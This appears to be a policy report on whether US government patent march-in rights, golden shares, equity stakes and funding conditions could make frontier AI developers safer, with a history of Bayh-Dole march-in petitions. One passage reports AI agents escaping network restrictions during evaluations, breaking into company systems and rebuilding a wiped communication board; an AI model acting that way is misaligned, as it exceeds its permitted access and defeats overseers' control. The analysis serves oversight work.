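# Government patent rights, golden shares and equity stakes as ways to make frontier AI developers safer

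## What rights a government can hold in an AI developer

A retained right is a power over a company or its technology that a government keeps after giving the company money, property or approval. A US agency that pays for research can, in some circumstances, make the owner of the resulting patent license it to others. A state that privatises a defence company can keep one special share that lets it block a foreign takeover. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A government with such rights over a frontier developer might be able to make it test its models more thoroughly, secure them better, or withhold one from release. That depends on what each right covers, and lawmakers and dealmakers wrote most of them for other purposes.

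Funding and ownership are attractive partly because they do not depend on new regulation. Executive Order 14110 required companies training large models to share safety test results with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes it as the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier development. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

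Since then the US government has become an active shareholder. *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, a public list kept by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, includes thirty deals announced since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, put the number of companies at over 20. Sancho (2026), in *Equity Stakes*, finds that this followed fifteen years without such activity, and that earlier waves of state shareholding around the world mostly coincided with economic crises, unlike the 2025 wave. In 2026 politicians on both left and right proposed public stakes in AI developers. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the largest AI companies to hand half their stock to a public fund, while Trump has floated voluntary stakes and OpenAI has reportedly offered one of 5%. In September Trump said he would not nationalise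 the leading labs, but answered "I might" when asked about taking shares in them, as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Much of the argument concerns who profits from AI. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, treats the question of which forms of ownership redistribute the gains separately from the question of which strengthen public oversight. This distinction is useful because a stake can be very profitable without giving the government any say in the company.

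### Patents, secrets, shares and boards

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the date of filing. In return, the inventor must publish how the invention works. A trade secret is valuable information that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep hidden. The law protects it against theft and breach of confidence for as long as it stays secret, but not against a rival who works it out independently. Much of what makes a frontier developer valuable is secret, including its training methods, its code and above all its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. The weights are stored as a file, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

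A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It normally gives its holder a portion of any profits the company pays out and a vote at shareholders' meetings. Shareholders control the company indirectly, by electing a board of directors that appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and can dismiss the chief executive. Companies can depart widely from this standard arrangement by issuing shares with extra votes or none, or by letting an outside body choose directors.

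The leading AI developers have departed from it. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company listed on the stock market in November 2026. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation owns only 26% of the business but appoints and removes every director. The size of a stake is therefore a poor guide to the power it carries. A government that bought a tenth of Anthropic's ordinary shares would lose any general vote in which the founders all voted against it, and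 it would have no say in choosing most of the board.

### Four families of right

A government gains rights in inventions by funding the research behind them. Under US law, these rights include the march-in right, which lets an agency make the owner of a patent on a federally funded invention license it to others, and the government-use licence, which lets the government use an invention for its own purposes without the owner's consent. They cover only the invention, so they do not give the government a board seat or let it see the company's other work.

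A veto share, usually called a golden share, is a special share that lets a state block only a specified list of company decisions. It often has little or no economic value. The US government took one in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. A veto over plant closures, for example, does not let the state order the company to build a plant.

An equity stake, in the form of ordinary shares, makes the government an owner like any other, with the votes and profits those shares carry. Sometimes the votes give it little influence. The U.S. government has a stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel, but it has no board seat or right to information and has agreed to vote with Intel's board on most questions, according to company filings reviewed in Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*.

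The last family of rights comes from conditions on money or property. A government that makes a grant or a loan, or leases out public land, can attach terms to the agreement, including a clawback, which makes the recipient repay if it breaks a condition. In principle, these terms can require almost anything the recipient will sign. They bind only companies that want the money, and generally only while the agreement runs. The government can also give them up in a later deal. Roytburg notes that when the US government became an Intel shareholder, it gave up the clawback and profit-sharing terms on an earlier $2.2 billion grant. A government can therefore have less control over what a company does as a part-owner than it had as a funder.

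A government can also act on a company without holding any of these rights. By mid-June 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on it, treatment that Axios (2026) described as typically reserved for foreign adversaries. *The Shareholder's Brake*, from the newsletter scenarica, reports that an executive order of 2 June lets the government preview frontier models for up to thirty days before launch, and that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to around twenty vetted partners at the White House's request. The government obtained that delay without owning any shares. Retained rights are best compared with powers like these, since a right that duplicates them adds little.

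### Earlier writing on partial control

Writers on AI policy had begun examining these options before anyone in Washington proposed a stake in an AI developer. The 2024 essay *Soft Nationalization*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, disputes the expectation that the US government will one day gather all frontier development into a new Manhattan Project. It defines total nationalisation as full public ownership and control, and soft nationalisation as a range of policy measures that increase a government's control without full ownership. The essay considers total nationalisation unlikely, partly because policymakers would fear losing the technical lead that competition has produced. Companies such as Microsoft and Google would also be hard to take over, because each is worth more than a trillion dollars and their AI work is closely tied to the rest of their business. The essay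 adds that a combination of lighter measures would probably meet the government's security needs.

The essay lists thirteen sets of levers. Most are forms of regulation, such as inspections, limits on customers, or approval before a large training run. One set is financial, ranging from a minority holding of perhaps 10 to 25%, through golden shares and majority ownership, to a full buyout. Another includes public ownership of intellectual property. A reader fairly objected that contracts and routine oversight should hardly be called nationalisation, and one of the writers conceded that the label fits some of the levers badly. Retained rights are a narrower and better-defined group, because each depends on something the government has given.

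*Soft Nationalization* forecasts what the government will do and leaves the effectiveness of each lever for later work. It also assumes that national security will be the motive. In one of its scenarios, an arms race with China, the government puts its own representatives on developers' boards to ensure that the labs' output accelerates defence projects, rather than to make the labs more cautious.

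Other papers consider greater government involvement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalisation, an independent state project and a public-private partnership as options, and largely leaves the choice between them to further research. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* examines the most extensive form, a single government-controlled project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. According to the paper, a government could come close to this without taking over any company, by monopolising the computing power needed for frontier training.

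Critics reject all of these rights. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control, and that safety is always among the reasons given. Even if he is right about the history, it does not settle whether a particular right over a particular company would work.

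### What steering toward safety would mean

A government's right can only improve safety by changing what a developer does. Four practices matter most. The developer can test a model before release, for example to find out whether it would help someone carry out a cyberattack. It can secure the model weights, since nobody can recall a stolen copy. It can report incidents to people outside the company. And it can delay or stop a training run or a release when test results are bad.

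Events in 2026 showed why the practices have to begin well before release. Between May and July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got around network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All of this happened during training and testing, when a power to block releases would not have helped.

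Under an agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee at OpenAI's foundation can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, Stokel-Walker reports. Normally, the chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether to release a model. The position at Anthropic is less clear. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate that such decisions go to the board. A government that acquires a seat on a developer's board may therefore find that the board does not make the decision it cares about.

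### Five questions to put to every right

Rosenbacke and colleagues set a demanding standard for control. Identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while doing so can still change the outcome. The power to warn or to publish a report does not qualify. Judged by that standard, a retained right can fail at any of five points:

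1. Does it reach the thing that is dangerous?
2. What triggers it?
3. Can the government see when the trigger is met?
4. Who decides, and what do they want?
5. What remedy follows, and how fast?

Reach comes first because good drafting elsewhere cannot fix a right that does not cover the source of the danger. The danger in a frontier model lies mainly in its weights and in what people or agents do with them. A patent right covers a published invention, which may be a small part of the model or no part of it. The trigger, meaning the event or finding that must occur before the government can use the right, raises a similar problem. If a golden share applies only to mergers and a change of headquarters, the government cannot use it when the company trains a hazardous model, and no golden share lists training a model as a trigger.

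Even a well-chosen trigger is useless if the government cannot tell when the company has met it. Shareholders in a private company may learn very little, and a government can become one of a public company's largest owners without any special right to information, as with Intel. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which covers models that developers use internally before or instead of releasing them, suggests that companies give government bodies targeted visibility in return for privileged access to public resources. This would help, but OpenAI's own engineers could see the warning signs for weeks, so the government would also need people who can interpret what it learns.

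The fourth question is how a stake would affect the government's motives. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a vested interest when weighing whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The sums are large enough to matter. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* calculates that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion is $60 billion. Huddleston and DeHaven worry that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that would lower the value of a company the state partly owns. Sanders expects instead that the public's votes and board seats would be used to block harmful decisions. Both are possible, and which one happens depends on who is in office and what they are accountable for, not on how the right is worded.

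The remedies often grouped under "government control" have different effects. A veto stops a decision, a clawback recovers money, and a majority on the board can replace the chief executive. Employees and investors may still force the reversal of a decision that the holder of a right was entitled to make. OpenAI's board was entitled to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. A right may also take too long to exercise. During the 2026 incident, OpenAI wiped a message board that its agents had been using to communicate, and within days of evaluations restarting the agents had built another. A right that takes a year of hearings to exercise is too slow for events like these. Some remedies may even be worse than doing nothing. A march-in licence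 lets more people use an invention, which helps when the invention is a scarce drug but could increase the risk when it is a dangerous model.

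## March-in rights: the law, the procedure and their reach over AI models

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 governs who owns an invention when the US government has paid for the research behind it. Before the Act, agencies followed differing policies and often kept the rights themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2016), Congress changed this because it accepted that no one would invest in turning early research into a product unless someone held a patent. For example, a drug company would be reluctant to pay for clinical trials of a compound that a university had discovered with federal money if rivals could copy the finished drug at once.

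The Act therefore lets universities, other non-profits and small businesses keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money. In 1983 President Reagan told agencies to treat large companies the same way, as far as the law allowed. In return, the recipient must report each invention to the agency that paid, choose within two years whether to keep ownership, apply for a patent, and state in the patent that the government supported the work. If it fails to report the invention or to apply, the government may take ownership. The government also keeps both a free licence for its own use and the march-in right.

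To march in, the agency that funded the research orders the patent's owner, or a company with an exclusive licence, to license the invention to a "responsible applicant" on reasonable terms. If the owner refuses, the agency can grant the licence itself. The patent remains valid, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the owner can presumably still enforce it against everyone else and collect royalties from the new licensee. The order does not normally stop the owner from using the invention.

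### The four triggers

Section 203 of title 35, the U.S. Code's *March-in rights* provision, allows an agency to march in only if it finds that at least one of four conditions holds:

1. **Practical application.** The owner has not taken effective steps to put the invention to practical use in a particular field, and is not expected to do so within a reasonable time.
2. **Health or safety.** A licence is necessary to relieve health or safety needs that the owner and its licensees are not reasonably satisfying.
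3. **Public use.** A licence is necessary to meet requirements for public use in federal regulations, which the owner and its licensees are not reasonably satisfying.
4. **Domestic manufacture.** An exclusive licensee has broken its promise to manufacture mainly in the United States, or the owner never obtained that promise and no agency waived it.

The section mentions only small businesses and non-profits, but another part of the Act, section 210(c) in the U.S. Code (2012), requires agencies to put the march-in right into all their funding agreements, including those with large companies. A frontier developer's size would therefore not exempt it.

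The law defines "practical application" as manufacturing the product, practising the process or operating the machine under conditions which show that the invention is in use and that its benefits are, so far as the law permits, "available to the public on reasonable terms". Most of the public argument about march-in rights has been over whether a very high drug price breaches the requirement of reasonable terms. For AI, the definition matters because a developer may use an invention heavily inside its own products and offer it to nobody else.

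None of the four conditions concerns harm that the invention itself causes. The Act's statement of purpose comes closest, because it includes protecting the public against "nonuse or unreasonable use of inventions". An agency has to consider that statement when it decides whether to march in, so a government lawyer could argue that reckless deployment of a model is unreasonable use. The argument would be weak, because the purposes do not add a fifth condition and the first of them is to promote the use of inventions.

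### From the first letter to the last appeal

The regulation 37 CFR 401.6 sets out the procedure. Its current text is in the eCFR's *Exercise of march-in rights*. In the table, "owner" includes an exclusive licensee.

| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The agency writes to the funding recipient and asks for an informal discussion | After 30 days without a reply, the agency may proceed. After a discussion, it has 120 days to start proceedings or drop the matter |
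| Formal notice | The agency gives its reasons and names the fields of use in which it may require a licence | Within the 120 days above |
| Reply | The owner may contest the proposal and the facts behind it | 30 days |
| Fact-finding | If the reply raises a genuine dispute over important facts, an official hears evidence | No limit |
| Argument | Both sides comment on the findings in writing. The recipient can also ask for an oral hearing | 30 days for written comments |
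| Decision | The head of the agency, or a delegate, decides | 90 days after fact-finding or the oral hearing, whichever is later |
| Appeal | The owner may petition the US Court of Federal Claims | 60 days to file. No limit on the case |

If both sides use all the time available and there is an oral hearing, the fixed periods before a decision add up to about 300 days. Fact-finding and any appeal take additional time. The agency could save months by acting faster, because the 120-day and 90-day periods are maximums. It has less control over the length of fact-finding, in which the owner should have the chance to appear with lawyers, present witnesses and confront the agency's witnesses. If the agency misses the 90-day deadline, the proceeding ends and it can never march in on the same facts and reasons.

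The rules on appeals cause further delay. Under section 203, an order must wait for the end of all appeals only if it rests on the practical application or public use trigger, so an order based on health or safety need not wait. The regulation, however, suspends every decision against the owner until appeals are over, whatever the trigger. Two law professors, Arti Rai and Rebecca Eisenberg, criticised the tolerance of long delays as at odds with the urgent needs that march-in is supposed to meet. The government could fix much of this for health or safety orders without Congress, because the obstacle is in a regulation managed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency.

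Even so, the process would be slow by the standards of AI development. A frontier developer may release several models before the agency reaches a first decision. The Department of Health and Human Services has cited the length of the proceedings as one reason for refusing a petition about a drug.

March-in power belongs to whichever agency funded the research, and that agency may have no expertise in AI safety. The Congressional Research Service mentions possible conflicts of interest, because officials may hope for jobs in the industry or may be named as inventors on the patents concerned. It lists moving the power to another body as an option for Congress.

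### Has the government funded a frontier model?

March-in rights arise from a funding agreement, which the Act defines as a contract, grant or cooperative agreement for experimental, developmental or research work that the federal government funds in whole or in part. The definition covers subcontracts but not ordinary purchases of finished products, so a department that buys access to a chatbot gains no march-in right over the model behind it.

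Frontier developers do have dealings with the government that look closer to research. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reports that xAI won a defence contract worth up to $200 million on the same day the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic described its own award as a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement" with a $200 million ceiling. Such agreements are a flexible kind of contract that may fall outside the Bayh-Dole Act, in which case the government has march-in rights over the resulting work only if it negotiated for them.

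According to FedScoop, 24 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed memorandums of understanding with the Energy Department for its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. OpenAI describes its memorandum as a framework for sharing information and coordinating, which could lead to later agreements on specific projects. A memorandum like this funds no research, so it creates no march-in rights, but the later agreements might. The department's *Genesis Mission Funding Agreement*, a sample contract for the programme, leaves the allocation of intellectual property to a separate agreement for each project.

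March-in rights are more likely to reach a frontier developer through a university's patent. *Intellectual Property* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, puts federal spending commitments for basic and applied research at about $102 billion in the 2023 fiscal year. Universities and colleges received about $42 billion of this and businesses about $17 billion. If a university patents a federally funded training method and gives a frontier developer an exclusive licence, march-in rights can apply to the developer even if it took no federal money itself. If the licence is non-exclusive, the funding agency would deal with the university instead.

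### Which inventions count

Besides showing that it funded the work, the agency must show that the invention is a "subject invention", meaning one that the recipient conceived or "first actually reduced to practice" while doing that work. Reducing an invention to practice roughly means making it work. If a company thinks of a new training method at its own expense but first gets it to work during a federal project, the method is a subject invention. A method that the company already had working before the project began is not, even if the project depends on it.

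Applying march-in rights to a frontier model could be very complicated, because developers build models from many methods, which they revise continuously, and staff may move between public and private projects. At best, the agency might establish that a few of those methods are subject inventions, and a march-in licence would cover only those few. If the recipient is a small business or a non-profit, the Act also makes it hard for the agency to require licences for the recipient's other inventions. The agreement must provide for this, the head of the agency must have approved the term and justified it in writing, and the agency must later find, after an opportunity for a hearing, that others need those inventions to use the funded one.

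According to GAO, NIST warns in its unfinished draft guidance on march-in that identifying a subject invention can be complex and require intensive fact-finding. Patents are an imperfect guide because some disclose federal support for inventions that do not meet the legal definition, while others omit the disclosure or get it wrong. In *Using Bayh-Dole Act March-In Rights to Lower US Drug Prices*, Ouellette and Sampat (2024) found 100 patents on new drugs in a government database of federally funded health research, 24 of which had no statement of government support when they were issued. A patent for the cancer drug Gleevec, filed in 2003, gained its statement only in 2019. An agency should not expect to find a complete and accurate list of the AI methods it paid for when the records are this poor even for drugs, which researchers and campaigners have examined for decades.

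### Patents cover little of what makes a model valuable

Even a clear subject invention may have little to do with what makes a model powerful or dangerous. The Act covers only inventions that are or may be patentable (and certain plant varieties). A new training method or chip design could qualify, but a file of model weights probably would not, nor would much of the practical knowledge that engineers gain from running large experiments.

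A march-in order gives the licensee permission to use the invention without being sued, but it does not make the owner hand anything over. For a simple drug, this permission may be nearly all a competitor needs, because a patent has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. A company with a licence to one of OpenAI's training methods would still lack OpenAI's weights, code and data. It would have to train its own model, at enormous cost, and the patent might not include the most important details.

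Companies can choose secrecy for this reason. GAO cites one researcher's estimate that only half of the firms that do research and development patent their innovations, and that some avoid patenting their most important ones because patents expire. It also cites a study that found that firms without patents produce more than half of all product innovation. These figures cover business in general and may not hold for AI, but frontier developers have good reason to keep their best methods secret.

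The Act does put some pressure on a funded company that prefers secrecy. The company has to report a patentable subject invention to the agency, and the government may take ownership if the company fails to report it or declines to seek a patent. Ownership is potentially a stronger power than march-in, but it would cover only the patentable method. The company would keep the weights and the unpatentable know-how unless the contract gave the government separate rights in data or software.

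### How much federally funded patents cover

GAO counted 129,643 US patents that disclose federal support and have application dates from 2000 to 2024. Of these, 13,720 (about 10.6%) fall under computer technology. GAO's table gives 5.1% because it divides by the total number of field labels, and a patent can have more than one. The true number of federally funded patents is probably higher, because some disclosures are missing. But computer technology is a far broader category than AI, and GAO's count does not show how many of these patents any company uses in a product.

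Drugs give a better idea of how often march-in could open a product to competitors. Ouellette and Sampat examined 883 patented new drugs approved from 1985 to 2022 and found that 68 had at least one patent covered by the Bayh-Dole Act, but only 18, or 2% of the total, had only such patents. The difference matters because a competitor needs permission under every patent that blocks it. If a drug has three blocking patents and the government can march in on one, the other two still keep the competitor out.

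March-in rights would probably be harder to apply to AI than to drugs. Drug companies patent nearly everything they sell, regulators publish lists of the patents on many drugs, and one estimate for 2005 put the average at only 3.5 patents per drug. GAO found no comparable average for products in other industries. A frontier model may involve many patented methods, some owned by other companies, as well as trade secrets that a patent licence does not cover. The 2% figure does not apply directly to AI, but there is no obvious reason to expect a higher one.

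### What "health or safety" means here

The health or safety trigger seems at first sight to fit dangerous AI. A model that can help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers creates a safety need, and the developer may not be doing enough to meet it.

The agency has to find that its action is "necessary" to relieve the health or safety need, and the only action section 203 offers is a licence. A licence can help when a drug is scarce, because a second supplier can relieve the shortage. Both of the health or safety examples that discuss price in NIST's draft guidance fit this pattern, as they involve respiratory masks and water purification in a public health emergency. But a second supplier does not reduce a danger that comes from the technology itself, because the first company can go on as before and another can now use the invention too.

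In theory, an agency might use a march-in licence to restrain a developer. Section 203 allows it to require an exclusive licence, which, depending on its terms, can shut out even the owner of the patent. The agency might therefore transfer control of a hazardous method to a more careful company, which could refuse to let the original developer use it. No agency has tried this and no court has ruled on it. The developer would argue that Congress wrote the Act to get inventions used, and it might have a good case. It could also switch to a different method. The restraint would depend on a private company being willing to sue a competitor for the sake of public safety.

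An agency could attach safety conditions to the new licence, since the terms need only be reasonable under the circumstances. Those conditions would bind the new licensee but not the developer whose conduct caused the concern.

Wider licensing would probably do less harm than the phrase "spreading a dangerous technology" suggests, because a published patent already discloses how the invention works, and criminals and hostile states are unlikely to wait for a licence. The extra users would mostly be lawful companies that had so far respected the patent. This could still increase risk, for example if a licence to a much cheaper training method allowed several more companies to build models with dangerous capabilities. But the main objection to march-in as a safety measure is that it leaves the original developer free to carry on, which would be true even if wider access did no harm.

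### The best case: a safety technique that its owner will not share

March-in makes more sense when the invention is a safety measure, because wider use may improve safety. Suppose university researchers use a federal grant to invent a test for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model and can trigger with a secret signal. The university patents the test and grants an exclusive licence to a frontier developer, Company A. Company A runs the test on its models and refuses to license it to Company B, which has no test as good.

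Most of the earlier obstacles disappear because the grant is a funding agreement, the researchers conceived the test while doing the funded work, and the patent describes it. The agency could propose a non-exclusive licence limited to testing AI models. Of the four triggers, practical application is open to the reply that Company A uses the test every day. The agency would have to answer that the benefits are not available to the public on reasonable terms. The health or safety trigger seems stronger, but the agency would need evidence that Company B's models are exposed to backdoors and that no other test would do. Company A would surely dispute both points, which would force a fact-finding.

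Say the agency moves quickly and issues its formal notice 30 days after its first letter. Company A replies on day 60. If fact-finding takes four months, it ends around day 180. Written comments then run until day 210, and a decision follows a few weeks later. Company A then has 60 days to go to court. Under the current regulation, Company B gets no licence until the appeals are over, even though the statute would let a health or safety order take effect at once.

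Company B ends up with permission to build the test from the published description, probably for a royalty. Company A keeps its improved version and the data it used to tune that version. Company B does not have to run the test, so march-in can remove a legal barrier for a developer that wants to be safer, but it cannot make a reluctant developer take more care.

A regulation could supply the missing duty. If a federal rule required developers to test for backdoors before release, and Company A's patent kept others from complying, the agency might be able to use the public use trigger. March-in would then stop Company A from profiting unfairly from a safety rule that all developers had to follow. This may be the most useful role for march-in in AI policy, though most of the safety benefit would come from the rule, and the statute suspends public use orders during appeals.

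The dispute might never get that far. The regulation has the agency begin with an informal discussion, in which it may consider alternatives to marching in, and Company A might prefer to offer Company B a licence on its own terms. Several people GAO interviewed valued march-in mainly for this kind of leverage. But a developer that dislikes the threat can avoid federally funded inventions and pay for its own research. The threat also works only if owners believe an agency would carry it out. *The Changing Framework of Intellectual Property Rights in Government Contracts and Grants*, by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, notes that the government told Harvard in August 2025 that it was starting the march-in process. When GAO published its study in February 2026, however, no agency had ever exercised the right.

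## The record of march-in requests since 1980

Federal agencies have received about a dozen march-in requests since Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act in 1980 and have granted none. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) received the first in 1997. GAO notes that there is no official list. One public account is *Bayh-Dole cases involving royalty free or march-in rights*, a timeline from Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), which campaigns for cheaper medicines. KEI has filed petitions itself and judges the agencies harshly, so its account of motives needs more caution than its dates.

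Most of the requests went to HHS, whose National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for much of the country's medical research. Most were about the price of drugs or other medical products. KEI's timeline includes no request to restrain a technology because it is dangerous. The CellPro and Fabrazyme petitions come closest to being about safety, because patients stood to lose a treatment altogether.

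### CellPro, 1997

CellPro sold a device called Ceprate, which doctors used to prepare bone marrow for transplants. Ceprate infringed patents owned by Johns Hopkins University, and a much larger company, Baxter, was developing a competing device under those patents. NIH grants had supported the research behind both devices. Johns Hopkins and its licensees sued to stop CellPro, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not yet approved Baxter's device.

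In March 1997 CellPro asked NIH to march in. One of its representatives was Birch Bayh, the former senator after whom the Act is named. The petition relied on two triggers, practical application and health or safety, because the patent's owner had no approved product and was trying to remove one that patients already used.

NIH's director, Harold Varmus, refused the request five months later. He found that Hopkins and Baxter were making real efforts to bring their device to market, and that patients' needs would be met as long as Ceprate stayed on sale. According to KEI, NIH did not allow Hopkins to enforce an injunction against Ceprate until the FDA had approved the competing device.

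CellPro went bankrupt and its device, Ceprate, disappeared, although some cancer doctors preferred it. KEI blames NIH's refusal to march in and reports that the outcome surprised the agency. The refusal may not have been the only cause, because CellPro had also lost the patent case in court. But a march-in licence could have lasted as long as the patents, whereas NIH had protected the supply of Ceprate only until a substitute arrived. CellPro would have found it hard to keep going with no future beyond that point.

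### Norvir and Xalatan, 2004 and 2012

In December 2003 Abbott raised the price of Norvir, an HIV drug, by 400%. The following month a group called Essential Inventions petitioned NIH, arguing that the public could no longer get the drug on reasonable terms. It proposed that generic manufacturers pay Abbott a 5% royalty and contribute to a research fund, so that lower prices would not mean less research. NIH held a public hearing, the only one in any march-in case. Bayh, who had petitioned for CellPro, testified in support of Abbott, a client of his law firm.

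While the petition was pending, Abbott offered to reverse the increase for federal programmes, which then covered roughly 70% of patients receiving HIV drugs. NIH refused the petition in July 2004. Its director, Elias Zerhouni, wrote that Congress should deal with drug pricing and suggested that the Federal Trade Commission was the right body to examine any anticompetitive conduct.

Essential Inventions had filed another petition on the same day about Xalatan, an eye drug that Pfizer sold in the United States for two to five times its price in 13 other rich countries. NIH refused that petition in September, reasoning that Pfizer had achieved practical application by making the drug and getting it to the public, and that "reasonable terms" did not mean the same price as abroad. In 2012 campaigners petitioned again over Norvir, which still cost more in the United States than in other rich countries,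 and NIH refused again.

NIH considers the practical application requirement met once a company has a product on the market, almost regardless of price. A frontier developer that used a federally funded method in a model it sold to the public could argue that it had met the requirement too.

### Fabrazyme, 2010

The 2010 request over Fabrazyme is perhaps the clearest case for the health or safety trigger. Fabrazyme treats Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, and was then the only approved treatment in the United States. Its maker, Genzyme, could not produce enough and was severely rationing it. In August, three petitioners asked HHS to open the patents to other manufacturers because the shortage was harming patients' health. According to KEI, several US patients became ill during the shortage and one died.

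NIH refused in December, mainly because a licence would not relieve the shortage soon. Any new manufacturer would need years of clinical testing and FDA approval. Genzyme was meanwhile working to restore its own supply.

Another company, Shire, already sold a similar drug, Replagal, in Europe. Patents helped keep Replagal out of the United States, but so did Genzyme's exclusive rights under the Orphan Drug Act, a law that rewards companies for treating rare diseases. A march-in licence does not affect those rights. NIH could do more in Europe, where the owner of the Fabrazyme patent, the Mount Sinai medical school, was seeking an injunction against Replagal. KEI reports that NIH kept monitoring the shortage after refusing to march in, and forced the school to stop seeking the injunction.

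The Fabrazyme refusal is easier to defend than the CellPro one, because CellPro was already selling a working product to patients. With Fabrazyme, the obstacle was manufacturing an approved drug, and a patent licence does not give a company the ability to do that. Similarly, a licence to use a training method does not give a developer a trained model.

### Xtandi, 2016 to 2023

The longest campaign was over Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that came from federally funded research at the University of California. It could cost as much as $178,000 a year without insurance. One person GAO interviewed put the US price in 2022 at around $190,000, compared with $30,000 to $57,000 in other rich countries.

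In January 2016, KEI and the Union for Affordable Cancer Treatment petitioned NIH and the Defense Department either to march in or to use the government's own free licence. In April a manufacturer, Biolyse Pharma, offered to supply Medicare and other federal programmes at $3 a pill, about 95% below what Medicare was paying. NIH's director, Francis Collins, rejected the petition in June. The petitioners appealed to the Secretary of HHS the following year, but Collins himself rejected the appeal against his decision.

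Two patients then petitioned the Army in 2019, and HHS received another petition in 2021. HHS refused the 2021 petition in March 2023, saying that the drug was widely available and that march-in would be a poor way to lower its price because the proceedings would be long and the patents had little time left. The patents named in the petitions expire between May 2026 and August 2027, so the argument about time was somewhat persuasive in 2023, but much less so in 2016, when the earliest expiry was still ten years away.

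### Does the threat work anyway?

March-in rights may influence companies that fear their use, even if no agency ever exercises them. *Do March-In Rights Ensure Access to Medical Products* (Treasure, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2015) is the main study of this effect. It draws on the Act's legislative history, the records of past NIH petitions and interviews with 12 experts on march-in. NIH had fully reviewed five petitions about four products, three of them over high prices, and had rejected them all. The experts disagreed about whether these rejections showed that the system was working as intended or needed reform. The study concludes that march-in rights can extract "minor concessions" from companies and that their existence may favour licensees who are more likely to bring an invention to market, but that they are unlikely to lower prices. Twelve interviews cannot show how often a threat works,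 but the cases fit this conclusion fairly well.

Abbott's offer on Norvir is the clearest concession an owner made during a petition. It benefited federal programmes but not private buyers, and KEI believes it also helped persuade NIH to refuse the petition. Publicity may have influenced Abbott as much as the legal risk did. In the CellPro and Fabrazyme cases, NIH stopped or discouraged an injunction without granting a licence.

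KEI also lists cases in which another company or the government got a licence through pressure:

- **Chromosome tests, 1999.** Ventana Medical Systems asked the Energy Department for access to a University of California patent that another company held under an exclusive licence. The parties settled after 30 months of fact-finding, and Ventana got its licence.
- **Stem cells, 2001.** HHS used its march-in authority as leverage to obtain an open licence on stem cell patents held by a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin.
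- **Bird flu vaccines, 2006.** The Centers for Disease Control threatened to march in on patents for a technique called reverse genetics, so that other companies could make vaccines. KEI records the threat but no result.

The Xtandi petitioners pressed their case for seven years, and HHS still found no reason to act. The case seems to differ from the successes in how much revenue the owner stood to lose by giving in. A licence for a competing test or for academic research may take only a small part of an owner's income, and Abbott could limit its price cut to some buyers, but a generic version of Xtandi at $3 a pill would have eliminated most of the drug's US revenue. A frontier developer might well agree to share a safety test under this sort of pressure, but it would be much less likely to postpone a major release because of a threat to one of its patents.

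When people praised march-in's leverage to GAO, as officials at NIH, the Defense Department and NASA did in 2009, they meant leverage to get inventions developed and sold. University officials described a related practice of setting development deadlines in their licences, so that if a company misses them, the university can end the licence and look for another company. This helps when an invention is going unused, but it does not slow down a company that is developing one too fast.

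Secrecy makes the effect of threats difficult to measure. Since 1984 the law has required agencies to keep confidential what patent owners tell them about their use of a funded invention, including anything the agencies learn in a march-in proceeding. *Proposals for Reforms*, a KEI briefing (Love, 2026), recommends that Congress let agencies publish this information again. Until it does, some threats may remain unknown, whether they succeeded or failed.

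### The draft guidance on price

The government has twice tried to settle whether a high price can justify marching in. In January 2021 NIST proposed a rule that price alone could not justify it. NIST received more than 81,000 comments, most of them about march-in. President Biden then told NIST to consider dropping the provision, and the final rule of March 2023 left it out. HHS refused the last Xtandi petition that same month.

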